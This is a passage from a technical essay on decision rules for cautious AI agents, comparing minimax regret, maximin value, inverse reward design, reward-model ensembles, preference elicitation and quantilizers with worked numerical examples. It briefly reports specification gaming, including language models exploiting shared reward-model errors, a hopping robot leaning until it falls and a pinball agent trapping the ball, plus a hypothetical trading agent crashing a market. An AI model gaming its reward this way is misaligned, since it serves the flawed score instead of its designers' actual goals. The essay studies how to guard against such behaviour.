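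Minimax regret can also make choices between pairs of options circular. Suppose that under three hypotheses option X is worth 0, 2 and 3, option Y is worth 3, 0 and 2, and option Z is worth 2, 3 and 0. If only X and Y are available, the largest regret is 3 for X and 2 for Y, so the agent chooses Y. By the same calculation it chooses Z over Y and X over Z. Someone who offered the agent one swap at a time could charge a small fee for each and leave it with the option it started with. An agent that foresaw all the offers could avoid this, because ending up with X minus three fees has a larger regret than keeping X.

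Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the rules by the axioms each one satisfies. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) list several such axioms, including "bonus invariance", which says that a fixed payment under one hypothesis should not affect the choice. The table compares four rules on three of these axioms. "Equal weights" means maximising expected value while treating all hypotheses as equally likely.

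| Rule | Same choice after a fixed payment under one hypothesis? | Same choice after duplicating a hypothesis? | Same choice after adding an option it doesn't pick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hurwicz's rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Anderson and Zachary show that no regret rule can have "yes" in every column without using probabilities. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule minimises a continuous function of an option's regrets that never falls when a regret rises. If the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is equivalent to maximising expected value under some set of probabilities.

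The proof relies on the fact that improving a third option under one hypothesis can raise the regrets of the other two options by the same amount. Independence requires the ranking of those two to stay the same, however large the increase. The comparison can therefore depend only on the differences between their regrets, and the only functions with this property rank options by a weighted sum, with weights that act as probabilities. So a designer who wants the agent to disregard both uncontrollable payments and unchosen options has to assign probabilities to the hypotheses, at least implicitly.

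Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin value only if the payoffs possible under different hypotheses overlap. If the payoffs under one hypothesis are always lower than those under the rest, as with the hopeless hypothesis, an agent can ignore that hypothesis without breaking the axioms. Puppe and Schlag report a similar condition for minimax regret.

The later paper *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) gives minimax regret its own axiomatic defence and brings several versions of the rule into one framework. Instead of full independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axioms require only that adding an option not change the choice among the old ones if, under every hypothesis, some old option is at least as good as the new one. The axioms therefore allow Gamble to change the choice, because it is the best option under the benign hypothesis,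 but not an option to wipe all the servers, because under every hypothesis some old option is at least as good.

Unlike maximin value, minimax regret also satisfies a version of the classical independence axiom. Mixing every option on the menu half and half with the same other option halves every regret, so the ranking stays the same. Lim and Park have since extended Stoye's approach to agents that receive data and need to stick to their plans once the data arrive.

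Stoye treats violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the observable sign of ambiguity, where a person has no single probability distribution in mind. Someone with a single distribution would maximise expected value, so no unchosen option could affect their choice. This helps explain the menu effect, but it doesn't show that a designer should accept it.

### Does the menu carry information?

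One defence is that unchosen options can be relevant because their availability is evidence about the world. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a polite person who won't take an apple if it might be the last one. If taking a second apple is also an option, there must be more apples, so the person can politely take one. This is a good reason to change one's mind, but it doesn't help with the server example, where the availability of Gamble is not evidence about whether the undocumented program exists. If it were, the agent should revise its hypotheses, which calculating regret doesn't do.

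A better version of the defence is that the menu shows what the agent could have achieved. A doctor who withholds an available cure falls further short than one who has no cure to give. When Gamble is on the menu, an agent that chooses Modest misses a gain of 24 if the update is benign.

However, this argument is strongest when the new option carries little risk, such as a gain of 30 against a possible loss of only 2. The agent would then choose the new option, and its ranking of the old ones wouldn't matter. The menu effect matters only when the agent rejects the new option, and here it rejects Gamble because the gain of 30 comes with a possible loss of 40. It seems odd to judge the safer options by a gain that the agent considers too dangerous to pursue.

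Manski replies to Chernoff that obeying the independence axiom is not a virtue in itself. He also notes that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other available option is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under some. None of the other three options dominates Bold. But if the agent can randomise, choosing Modest four times in five and Gamble otherwise does dominate it, with expected values of 10.8 and −9.6, compared with 10 and −10 for Bold.

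### Discounting improbable hypotheses

Halpern and Leung propose giving each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. The agent multiplies each option's expected regret under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight, then picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. This is the same as ordinary minimax regret when all weights equal 1, and the same as maximizing expected value when there is only one hypothesis.

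After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weights become 1 and about 0.39. On the original menu, the largest weighted regret is about 3,900 for continuing and 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. If it hears that more and more cupcakes are intact, the second weight approaches zero and the robot ends up maximising expected value. The method assumes that the process generating the observations does not change over time.

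Weighting the hypotheses can undo the effect of Gamble. If the hazardous hypothesis has weight 1, the server agent that can't randomise chooses Bold only when the benign hypothesis has a weight above about 0.42. Between about 0.07 and 0.42 it returns to Modest, and below that it waits. This improves considerably on ordinary minimax regret, which counts an unlikely opportunity as much as a likely one.

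But the weights discount dangers as well as opportunities. If the benign hypothesis has weight 1 and the hazardous one less than 0.5, the agent chooses Gamble. An agent maximising expected value at the same odds would also choose Gamble, so this may be reasonable, but only if the weights are right. The designer must again judge how likely the hypotheses are, although the agent still takes a worst case over them.

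### Keeping a margin from the worst option

*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) defines an option's safety under a hypothesis as its value minus the value of the worst available option, whereas minimax regret compares each option with the best. The agent chooses the option whose lowest safety across the hypotheses is highest. In the formula for the other rules, b(θ) becomes the lowest value that any option achieves under θ.

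They illustrate the rule with hunters running from a bear, where each hunter needs only to outrun the slowest. On a wet road, sprinting covers a distance of 1 and hustling covers 3. On a dry road, sprinting covers 9 and hustling covers 6. Each is the worst option on one kind of road, so both have a lowest safety of 0. If hunters can also jog, which covers 2 on either road, hustling is never the worst option, so it becomes the choice, even though jogging is worse than hustling on both roads.

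People's choices between two options do sometimes seem to depend on whether a third is available. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When 115 other people were also offered an ugly pen, 46% chose the good pen and 2% the ugly one. Minimax regret can't explain this shift, because adding an option that is worse than another under every hypothesis never changes the best achievable value.

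Maximin safety looks worse than minimax regret as a rule for a cautious agent. On the original server menu, it selects Modest. If the agent can also wipe every server, an option worth −20 if the update is benign and −50 if it is hazardous, the lowest safety is 20 for Wait, 26 for Modest and 30 for Bold. The agent now chooses Bold because a much worse option is available. Adding Gamble instead of the wipe has the same effect. Staying ahead of the worst option makes sense for someone in a group chased by a bear, who only needs to outrun one other person, but the server agent has no competitors.

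### When gains have no limit

Regret compares each option with the best achievable value, so it is useful only if that value is finite. Suppose that for every whole number n the server agent has an option that gains n if the update is benign and loses n if it is hazardous. Under the benign hypothesis, the achievable gain has no upper limit, so Wait, Modest, Bold and every new option have infinite regret. Minimising the largest regret then gives no reason to prefer any of them. Halpern and Leung exclude such cases by assuming that the values on every menu have an upper bound.

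The same thing can happen when the best value under each hypothesis is finite. Suppose there are infinitely many buttons, and under hypothesis n, pressing button n yields a value of n and pressing any other button yields zero. An agent that presses button n with probability p(n) has a regret of n(1 − p(n)) under that hypothesis. The probabilities must add up to one, so p(n) becomes very small for large n and the regret grows without limit. Every policy therefore has infinite maximum regret, even if it randomises. Weighting the hypotheses can help here if the weights shrink fast enough, for example if hypothesis n has weight 1/n, but it can't help with the server agent's unlimited bets unless the benign hypothesis has a weight of zero.

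Maximin value still works when gains are unlimited, and the agent facing the unlimited bets waits. But unlimited losses are a problem for maximin value, because every option may then have a worst case of minus infinity.

A designer can restore finite regrets by capping the values, but the agent's behaviour then depends on the cap. If gains above S count only as S, an agent choosing among the unlimited bets without randomising picks a stake of about S/2, for the same reason as with the doubling stakes. Raising the cap from 1,000 to a million therefore raises the stake from about 500 to about half a million. This problem is worse when the agent is unsure of its goal, because the candidate goals may not share a scale on which to set a cap.

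## What changes when the agent is unsure of its goal?

So far, the server agent has been unsure about an old program but has known how good or bad each outcome would be. A designer may be unsure about that too, or may want the agent to treat its stated goal as a rough guess. The hypothesis set then contains possible goals, usually written as reward functions, which assign numbers to the agent's actions or their outcomes. Finding the worst case over goals requires comparing numbers from different reward functions, and it isn't obvious that such a comparison means anything.

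### A zero and a unit

Adding a constant to the value of every policy doesn't change a goal, because the differences between policies stay the same. The constant has to apply to whole policies, since adding 1 to the reward for each step can change an agent's behaviour if some policies finish the task sooner than others. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the goal either. The zero and the size of a degree on a temperature scale are similarly conventions, which is why Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit.

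Suppose option A is worth 3 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, while option B is worth 1 under both. The table shows how restating goal 2 affects each rule's choice when the agent doesn't randomise.

| Goal 2 | A and B under goal 2 | Lowest values of A and B | Maximin choice | Largest regrets of A and B | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | B | 1 and 2 | A |
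| Plus 10 | 10 and 11 | 3 and 1 | A | 1 and 2 | A |
| Times 3 | 0 and 3 | 0 and 1 | B | 3 and 2 | B |

Goal 2 favours B in every row, so nothing of substance has changed. Yet adding 10 to its values changes the maximin choice, and multiplying them by 3 changes the minimax regret choice. The maximin choice also depends on the unit. If somebody adds 10 to goal 2 and then divides by 20, its values are 0.5 and 0.55, and the maximin agent chooses B again. "The worst case over goals" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes both a zero and a unit, while regret requires only the unit.

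The insurance payment in the server example also added 10 under one hypothesis, but the company would really receive that money, so a defender of maximin value could say that it mattered to the guaranteed minimum. That defence isn't available here, because adding 10 to goal 2 corresponds to nothing in the world. Someone who wants a worst case over goals has to choose what zero stands for. This means choosing the reference point b(θ), which determines whether the rule is minimax regret, baseline-relative pessimism or something else.

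The unit is harder to fix, and assigning probabilities to the goals doesn't help. If the two goals are equally likely, A has the higher average value in the original version (1.5 against 1), but B does once goal 2's values are multiplied by 3 (2 against 1.5). Economists have the same difficulty when they weigh one person's gain against another's loss. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret over a list of decision problems that may have different reward functions, and whoever writes those functions also chooses the units, perhaps without noticing.

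One fix is to rescale every goal so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The best achievable value is then the same under every goal, so the two rules agree. In the example, A scores 1 and 0 and B scores 0 and 1, which is a tie. But the scores now depend on which options are available. If someone adds an option worth −7 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, B's score under goal 1 rises from 0 to 0.8, and both rules choose B. Maximin value therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which it satisfied before rescaling. Rescaling also gives a goal that barely distinguishes the options as much influence as one for which a great deal is at stake. The same question of scale arises for side-effect penalties that use auxiliary goals.

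### Goals learned from comparisons

The missing zero causes practical trouble for language models. Developers often train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response 2 to response 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Only the difference matters, so no number of comparisons can reveal the zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant. The comparisons do fix a unit of sorts, since a difference of 1 predicts that people agree 73% of the time and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. But this measures how predictable people's choices are, which need not match how much the outcome matters to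 them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained several reward models and combined their scores to make errors harder to exploit. They note that when each model adds a different constant for each prompt, as can happen, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". They solved this with a training penalty that pulls the scores of each pair of responses towards a sum of zero, so that zero falls roughly halfway between them. Measuring each response's shortfall from the best-scoring response under the same model would also have cancelled the constants.

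Even with the zero fixed, taking the minimum of the reward models' scores did worse overall than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. No way of combining the scores prevented the language model from exploiting errors that all the reward models shared. For example, assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Planning for the worst case over goals, whether by value or by regret, therefore protects only against mistakes on which the hypotheses disagree.

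### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes the reward function with dirt paths, grass and targets in mind, but doesn't think about lava, which the robot later encounters.

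Each route ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and a goal is a list of weights w, so the route's reward is w·φ(ξ). Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows Alice's written reward in the training environment. Alice is assumed to be more likely to write a reward function the better the resulting behaviour serves her true goal:

P(written reward, given w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

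Here β measures how good a designer she is, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. Multiplying by the prior probability of w and rescaling gives the robot's beliefs about her goal. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the formula, and seeing her reward function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. The robot still considers it plausible that lava is terrible or that it is wonderful.

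The robot then draws a sample of goals from these beliefs and plans for the worst of them. This is maximin value, and the paper's appendix shows how it goes wrong without a zero. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and someone restates the features so that those of the second action are all zero. The second action then scores 0 under every goal, and the robot takes it unless the first action is better under all of them. Restating the features the other way round would make the first action the default. As the appendix puts it, "Rewards need a reference point". It tries three, subtracting a different amount from the reward under each sampled goal w:

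| Reference point | Amount subtracted | What the robot does when very unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The reward of the starting state | Tries to stay where it is |
| Training feature counts | w·φ̃ | Tries to behave as it would have in training |
| Log normalising constant | The logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all routes | Looks for a route that compares fairly well under every goal |

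The first two are forms of baseline-relative pessimism, and the third is a smoothed form of regret. Suppose there are N routes, and the best has value v under some goal. The sum of exponentials is at least exp(v) and at most N times exp(v), so its logarithm lies between v and v + log N. Subtracting this logarithm from a route's value gives the negative of the route's regret, minus an amount between 0 and log N.

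In the example with goals 1 and 2, the amounts subtracted are 3.13 and 1.31. The lowest results are −1.31 for A and −2.13 for B, so the agent chooses A. It switches to B if goal 2 is multiplied by 3. Both choices match those under minimax regret. But the extra amount depends on how many options come close to the best one, so adding copies of an option can change the agent's choice, whereas copies don't affect exact regret. If the original menu contained four copies of B, the lowest results would be −2.47 for A and −2.43 for B, and the agent would choose B.

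In an initial comparison of planning methods, the training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a route like those it already knew. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. Another reason may be that minimizing the largest regret doesn't reliably steer the robot away from lava. Under a goal that values lava highly, a route that avoids it falls far short of the best one. If lava could be worth 10 or −10, the largest regret is the same whether the robot steps on it or stays off.

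*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives agents that learn from demonstrations a similar choice. In the worst share of cases, the agent can protect either its own return or its return minus the demonstrator's. The paper calls the second "baseline regret", although it compares the agent with the demonstrator rather than with the best achievable policy. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), subtracting the demonstrator's return makes it riskier to explore places the demonstrator never visited, which is roughly what a designer worried about hazards such as lava would want.

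### Lavaland and the pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often the robot stepped on lava and compared that with the count for a robot that took the written reward literally.

In two versions, the robot could directly sense the type of terrain. One only introduced lava. The other gave the robot two sensors that agreed in training, but in the test, lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other. The literal robot could go for the lava as if it were a target. The cautious robot preferred the target that both sensors recognized, because it had no evidence about which sensor Alice's goal depended on.

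Two harder versions gave the robot only 50 numbers for each square, with no direct signal for lava. When the written reward was a linear function of those numbers, the results were much like those of the simple versions. When it used the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, both robots did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. Across the experiments, the cautious robot avoided lava more often than the literal one. This is good evidence that the inference works in a toy world, but it requires a prior that includes something close to the true goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the prior would probably not meet this requirement if, for instance, the features were just the colours of the terrain.

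They also point out that the robot avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. It has no evidence about gold either, so its sample of goals includes some that make gold terrible. Whether this caution amounts to paralysis depends on how many of the other goals favour the gold and by how much. Minimax regret would make the robot more willing to go after the gold, but also to walk on the lava. Under either rule, the robot can't tell the two cases apart without more information, most obviously from the designer.

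Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls the problem "blindness to success" and has the agent ask a person which of several reward functions works best in each new environment. The agent chooses the questions expected to be most informative about the goal, and plans cautiously in the meantime.

### Asking questions to reduce regret

An agent doesn't need to know everything about a goal to act well on it. Suppose option A is worth between 4 and 6 and option B between 0 and 3. A is certainly better, so its maximum regret is already zero and no question could improve the choice. But A's lowest possible value is only 4, and an agent trying to raise that figure might keep asking about A needlessly.

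*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses regret to decide both what the agent should do and what it should ask. A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Here the agent knows how the world works but has only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It asks "is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so each answer halves the range for that reward.

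People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing each question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. If the gamble is always between the same best and worst outcomes, the answers also share a scale on which the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

One way for an agent to choose a question is to ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values. Another, called "current solution", multiplies each range by how often the agent's current policy, or an imagined opponent's policy, would collect that reward, then asks about the reward with the largest result. The opponent chooses its policy and the reward function to make the agent's regret as large as possible. If neither policy ever collects a certain reward, asking about it can't reduce the largest regret.

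On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, an agent that followed minimax regret and asked "current solution" questions reduced its largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had usually found a nearly optimal policy within 50 questions, and needed the rest to prove that the policy was optimal. By then, the ranges of possible reward values still added up to 67.8% of their original total, so the agent found an optimal policy with most of its uncertainty about the goal unresolved. Asking about the widest range instead reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

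Agents that followed maximin value did much worse on true regret, measured against the real reward function. The minimax regret agent asked more useful questions, so after the first few it also had higher guaranteed values, even though the maximin agents were maximising that value. A second test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. The minimax regret agent asked about 12% of them and the maximin agent about 68%.

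This is probably the best argument for minimax regret when the goal is uncertain and someone can answer questions. However, maximin policies are much quicker to compute. Exact regret calculations were feasible only for small problems, although an approximation kept the average error well under 10%. Another limitation is that the answers came from a simulated user who never made a mistake.

The guarantee covers only the options the agent had when it asked. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound on regret for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another, and that a small bound doesn't mean the agent has learned what people value. It also notes that the method can't predict how many questions it will take to reach a given bound. If the agent gains new abilities, their value may depend on rewards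 it never asked about, so it would have to recalculate its regret and perhaps ask again.

### Learning to be cautious

Sometimes nobody is available to answer the agent's questions, or asking is one of its options but has a downside. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent could discover cautious actions for itself. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same experience, each starting from different random settings. The networks' predictions are mostly similar in familiar situations but can differ in new ones, so together the networks serve as a set of hypotheses about the goal.

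The agent chooses its policy by the k-of-N rule. It repeatedly draws N reward models, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on their average. If k equals N, it maximises average value. If k is 1 and N is large, it comes close to maximin value. The algorithm's objective is based on value rather than regret, and the "regret minimization" in its name refers to how it searches for a policy.

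In the server example, an agent using 1-of-20 treats the hazardous hypothesis as true whenever it turns up at least once in 20 draws. The agent chooses Bold if the hypothesis has a probability of 1%, which gives it an 18% chance of turning up. It chooses Modest at 5%, where the chance is 64%, and Wait at 10%, where the chance is 88%. A hopeless hypothesis is also less likely to determine the choice than under pure maximin. With probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% for the benign, hazardous and hopeless hypotheses, the scores are −9.1 for Wait, −9.8 for Modest and −14.7 for Bold, so the agent waits, whereas pure maximin would choose Bold.

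In the first task, the agent saw handwritten digits and earned 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 otherwise. It could instead choose a "help" action that always earned 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed it pictures of clothing and letters, with no further rewards. When they computed a policy for each picture separately, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. These rates were 46 and 69 times those of an agent that used a single reward model. The 1-of-20 agent still named 96.9% of familiar digits correctly and asked for help with 2.8% of them.

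When they computed one policy for all the pictures together, help with clothing fell to 29%, and help with letters to 3–6%. A reward model that is bad for the agent on one picture may be good for it on the next, so the worst model for the whole collection isn't very bad for any single picture. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in Lavaland. Their robot was much more reliable when it took the worst goal separately at each step, because no single sampled goal then had to penalise every kind of unfamiliar terrain. A worst case over goals can therefore be much weaker than it sounds if each goal has to cover many situations.

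The help task doesn't favour one rule over the other. Suppose the agent has ten hypotheses, one for each digit label that could be correct. The best achievable value is 1 under every hypothesis, so maximin value and minimax regret agree. Asking for help guarantees 0.25, while guessing at random gives an expected 0.1. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues lowered the reward for asking to 0.1, cautious agents asked less often, and when they raised it to 0.5, agents asked almost every time. How cautious an agent looks may depend as much on the reward for asking as on the rule.

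In other tasks the cautious action was less obvious. In one, labels with higher numbers earned more when correct and lost more when wrong, and the more pessimistic agents chose lower numbers for unfamiliar pictures. In another, asking for help was worthwhile only when a signal showed that help was available, and the more pessimistic agents never asked for it without the signal. In a simple driving game, the agent had previously seen obstacles only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the more pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Some of the reward models had generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it.

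The agent had to learn this caution from data. When the reward models had seen only 1% of the digits, making the agent more pessimistic didn't make it ask for help more often, because the models hadn't yet learned that help always earned the same small reward. With 10% of the digits, pessimism did make the agent more cautious, and the effect was even stronger than with the full dataset. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explained in a 2021 version of the paper that a robust agent asks for help because the models' reward predictions agree for that action and disagree for the others. Besides being pessimistic, an agent that plans for the worst case needs to have learned that at least one of its options is safe.

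## Which of the two rules does a quantilizer follow?

A designer who cannot list the goals an agent should consider may still trust the way people ordinarily do the job. A quantilizer relies on that trust. It ranks the actions people would take by an imperfect score, keeps the top few per cent, and picks one at random.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. The agent might cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalize crashes. Human traders rarely crash the market, so an agent that stays fairly close to what they do is unlikely to crash it either.

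### The guarantee

Let D be the trusted base distribution, which gives the probability D(a) that a person would take action a, and let U(a) be the action's score. The designer chooses a fraction q. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions that together have probability q under D and draws one of them in proportion to D. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

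Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the score leaves out. Nobody knows these costs, but the designer believes that they average at most k when people act. The quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as people do, so its expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a) ≤ k/q

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An agent that draws from the top tenth therefore causes at most 10 times the hidden cost that people cause, and one that draws from the top hundredth at most 100 times.

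This makes quantilizing the maximin-value answer to a particular problem. The hypothesis set contains every pattern of non-negative costs that averages at most k under D. For any policy S, let t be the largest ratio of S(a) to D(a). The worst pattern puts all the hidden cost on the action with that ratio, which gives an expected cost of kt, so the policy guarantees

(expected score under S) − k · t

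For a given t, the agent can't take any action more than t times as often as people do. It gets the highest expected score by taking the top-scoring actions at this limit until the probabilities add up to one. This policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, so only the choice of q remains. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's proof and points out that a policy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that people never take.

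### A hundred actions

Suppose people choose equally often among 100 actions, which score 1 to 100. An agent that draws from the top m actions has an average score of 100.5 − m/2 and an expected hidden cost of at most 100k/m. With k = 1, some of the possibilities are:

| Policy | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top action | 100 | 100 | 0 |
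| Draw from the top 5 | 98 | 20 | 78 |
| Draw from the top 14 | 93.5 | 7.1 | 86.4 |
| Draw from the top 50 | 75.5 | 2 | 73.5 |
| Imitate people | 50.5 | 1 | 49.5 |

Drawing from the top 14 actions gives the best guarantee. As k rises, the agent should draw from more actions. At k = 10 the top 45 is best, with a guarantee of 55.8, and from k = 50 upward imitation is best. Imitation is not quite paralysis, and an agent that departs from what people do may lose heavily, since a single action could carry a hidden loss of 5,000 when k is 50.

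The guarantee depends on the designer's estimate of k, and it is hard to estimate a harm that nobody has noticed. If the designer assumes k = 1 and k is really 10, drawing from the top 14 guarantees only 22.1, while imitation would have guaranteed 40.5.

The agent draws at random because if it always took one action, such as the one that scores 90, that action might carry all the hidden cost and have a value of −10. Some people would also leave out the highest-scoring actions as the most suspicious. This doesn't improve the guarantee, which depends on how thinly the agent spreads its choices and not on which actions it chooses. Leaving them out would make sense if the designer had evidence that hidden costs are concentrated among those actions, but in Taylor's problem the designer has no such evidence.

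### What minimax regret would choose

In this problem, the best achievable value is the highest U(a) − c(a). The largest regret also occurs when all the hidden cost falls on one action, because the regret under a weighted average of cost patterns is never more than the same weighted average of their regrets. The other 99 actions then keep their full scores, so the best achievable value is 100, or 99 if the cost falls on the top action.

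A policy's largest regret then lies between 99 − v and 100 − v, where v is its guaranteed value. Apart from a constant, the two objectives therefore differ by at most 1, the gap between the best and second-best scores. With k = 1, the minimax regret agent takes the top action 8.1% of the time and each of the next 13 about 7.1%, while the quantilizer takes each of the 14 about 7.1% of the time. The largest regret is 13.5 for the minimax regret agent and 13.6 for the quantilizer.

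The agreement depends on that small gap. If the top action scored 150 instead of 100, the maximin agent would draw equally from the top ten actions, so it would take the top one 10% of the time. The minimax regret agent would take it 56% of the time, because missing a real 150 would be a large shortfall. This would reduce the guaranteed value from 90.5 to about 69.8. But a score far above all the others could also be a mistake, so maximin value seems the better rule for what quantilizers are meant to do.

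When imitation is the baseline, baseline-relative pessimism chooses the same policy as maximin value. Whichever actions carry the worst-case cost, the imitator's average cost is k, so the rule subtracts the same 49.5 from every policy's guaranteed value.

### Hidden rewards as well as hidden costs

The hidden cost considered so far could only make the score too high. Carey replaces it with a hidden reward that may be positive or negative, and assumes only that this reward averages at least −k when people act. The best policy then depends on how large the hidden gains and losses can be.

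| Possible hidden rewards | Maximin value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilize | Almost the same, if the top scores are close |
| Losses and gains of any size | Imitate | Every policy has infinite regret |
| Capped losses, gains of any size | Optimise fully or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Every policy has infinite regret |

When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, any departure from imitation is unsafe. An agent that departs from D takes some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first has a huge hidden loss and the second a huge hidden gain, the two can cancel out for people but not for the agent. Taylor recognised a similar problem, and MIRI lists it as a weakness of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This worry seems realistic for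 an agent whose actions have long-term consequences that nobody can trace.

As with the unlimited bets earlier, minimax regret gives no guidance in that case, because an action the agent seldom takes could have an arbitrarily large hidden gain.

Small hidden gains lower the guarantee less. If each action can have a hidden gain of up to 1, with k still equal to 1, the best choice becomes the top 20 and the guarantee falls from 86.4 to 81.5. Gains on 99 actions now allow a loss of up to 199 on the remaining one, compared with at most 100 before.

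Suppose instead that no action can lose more than 20, but gains are unlimited. Always taking the top action then guarantees 80, while drawing from the top 14 guarantees only 73.5. Spreading the choices gives no protection, because every one of the top 14 could lose the full 20 while a large hidden gain on some low-scoring action keeps people's average respectable. If the cap on losses were above 50.5, imitation would be better.

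However, the cap on losses is not enough to justify full optimisation. If hidden gains are impossible, the average of k again limits how many actions can be bad, and drawing from the top 14 still guarantees 86.4. Always taking the top action guarantees more only if the cap is below about 13.6.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the score did not match the designer's goal. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to discourage. Carey approximated quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human attempts.

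The quantilizers did better than the fully optimising agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where hidden rewards could not be positive, so the theory's guarantee was strongest there. These results support limiting optimisation, but they are weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitation.

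### One decision after another

MIRI's announcement also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a company has ten backups of its data, and on each of ten nights there is a 0.1 probability that its staff delete one to save space. Deleting a backup scores well, so an agent that quantilizes each night with q = 0.1 always deletes one. Each deletion is ten times as likely as it would be with the staff in charge, but the loss of all ten backups is ten billion times as likely.

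If every deletion did a fixed amount of harm, quantilizing each night separately would be acceptable, because the total harm would be at most ten times what the staff cause. It becomes a problem when the harm depends on the combination of deletions. The agent can avoid this problem by quantilizing over complete ten-night plans, which keeps the chance of losing every backup to at most one in a billion, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of nights.

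Vanessa Kosoy's extension to Markov decision processes deals with this by attaching the unknown cost to states of the world instead of actions. The cost is never negative, and it averages at most k over the states that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent then maximises

(expected reward) − k · (the largest ratio, over all states, of its time in a state to the reference policy's time there)

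This is the earlier formula with states in place of actions, and it is again maximin value. The staff almost never run out of backups, so the agent has a strong reason not to either, but only if the description of a state includes the number of backups left.

The agent can't simply draw from the top of a list of states, because it has to pass through some states to reach others. Kosoy (2018) proves in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that an exact solution can still be found in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a constant factor.

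Maximin value and minimax regret may differ more here than in the example with 100 actions. A hidden cost on one action left the other 99 unaffected, but a hidden cost on one state can make every good plan much worse if they all pass through that state. The best achievable value then drops sharply, so a minimax regret agent has less reason to guard against that cost.

### Limited information

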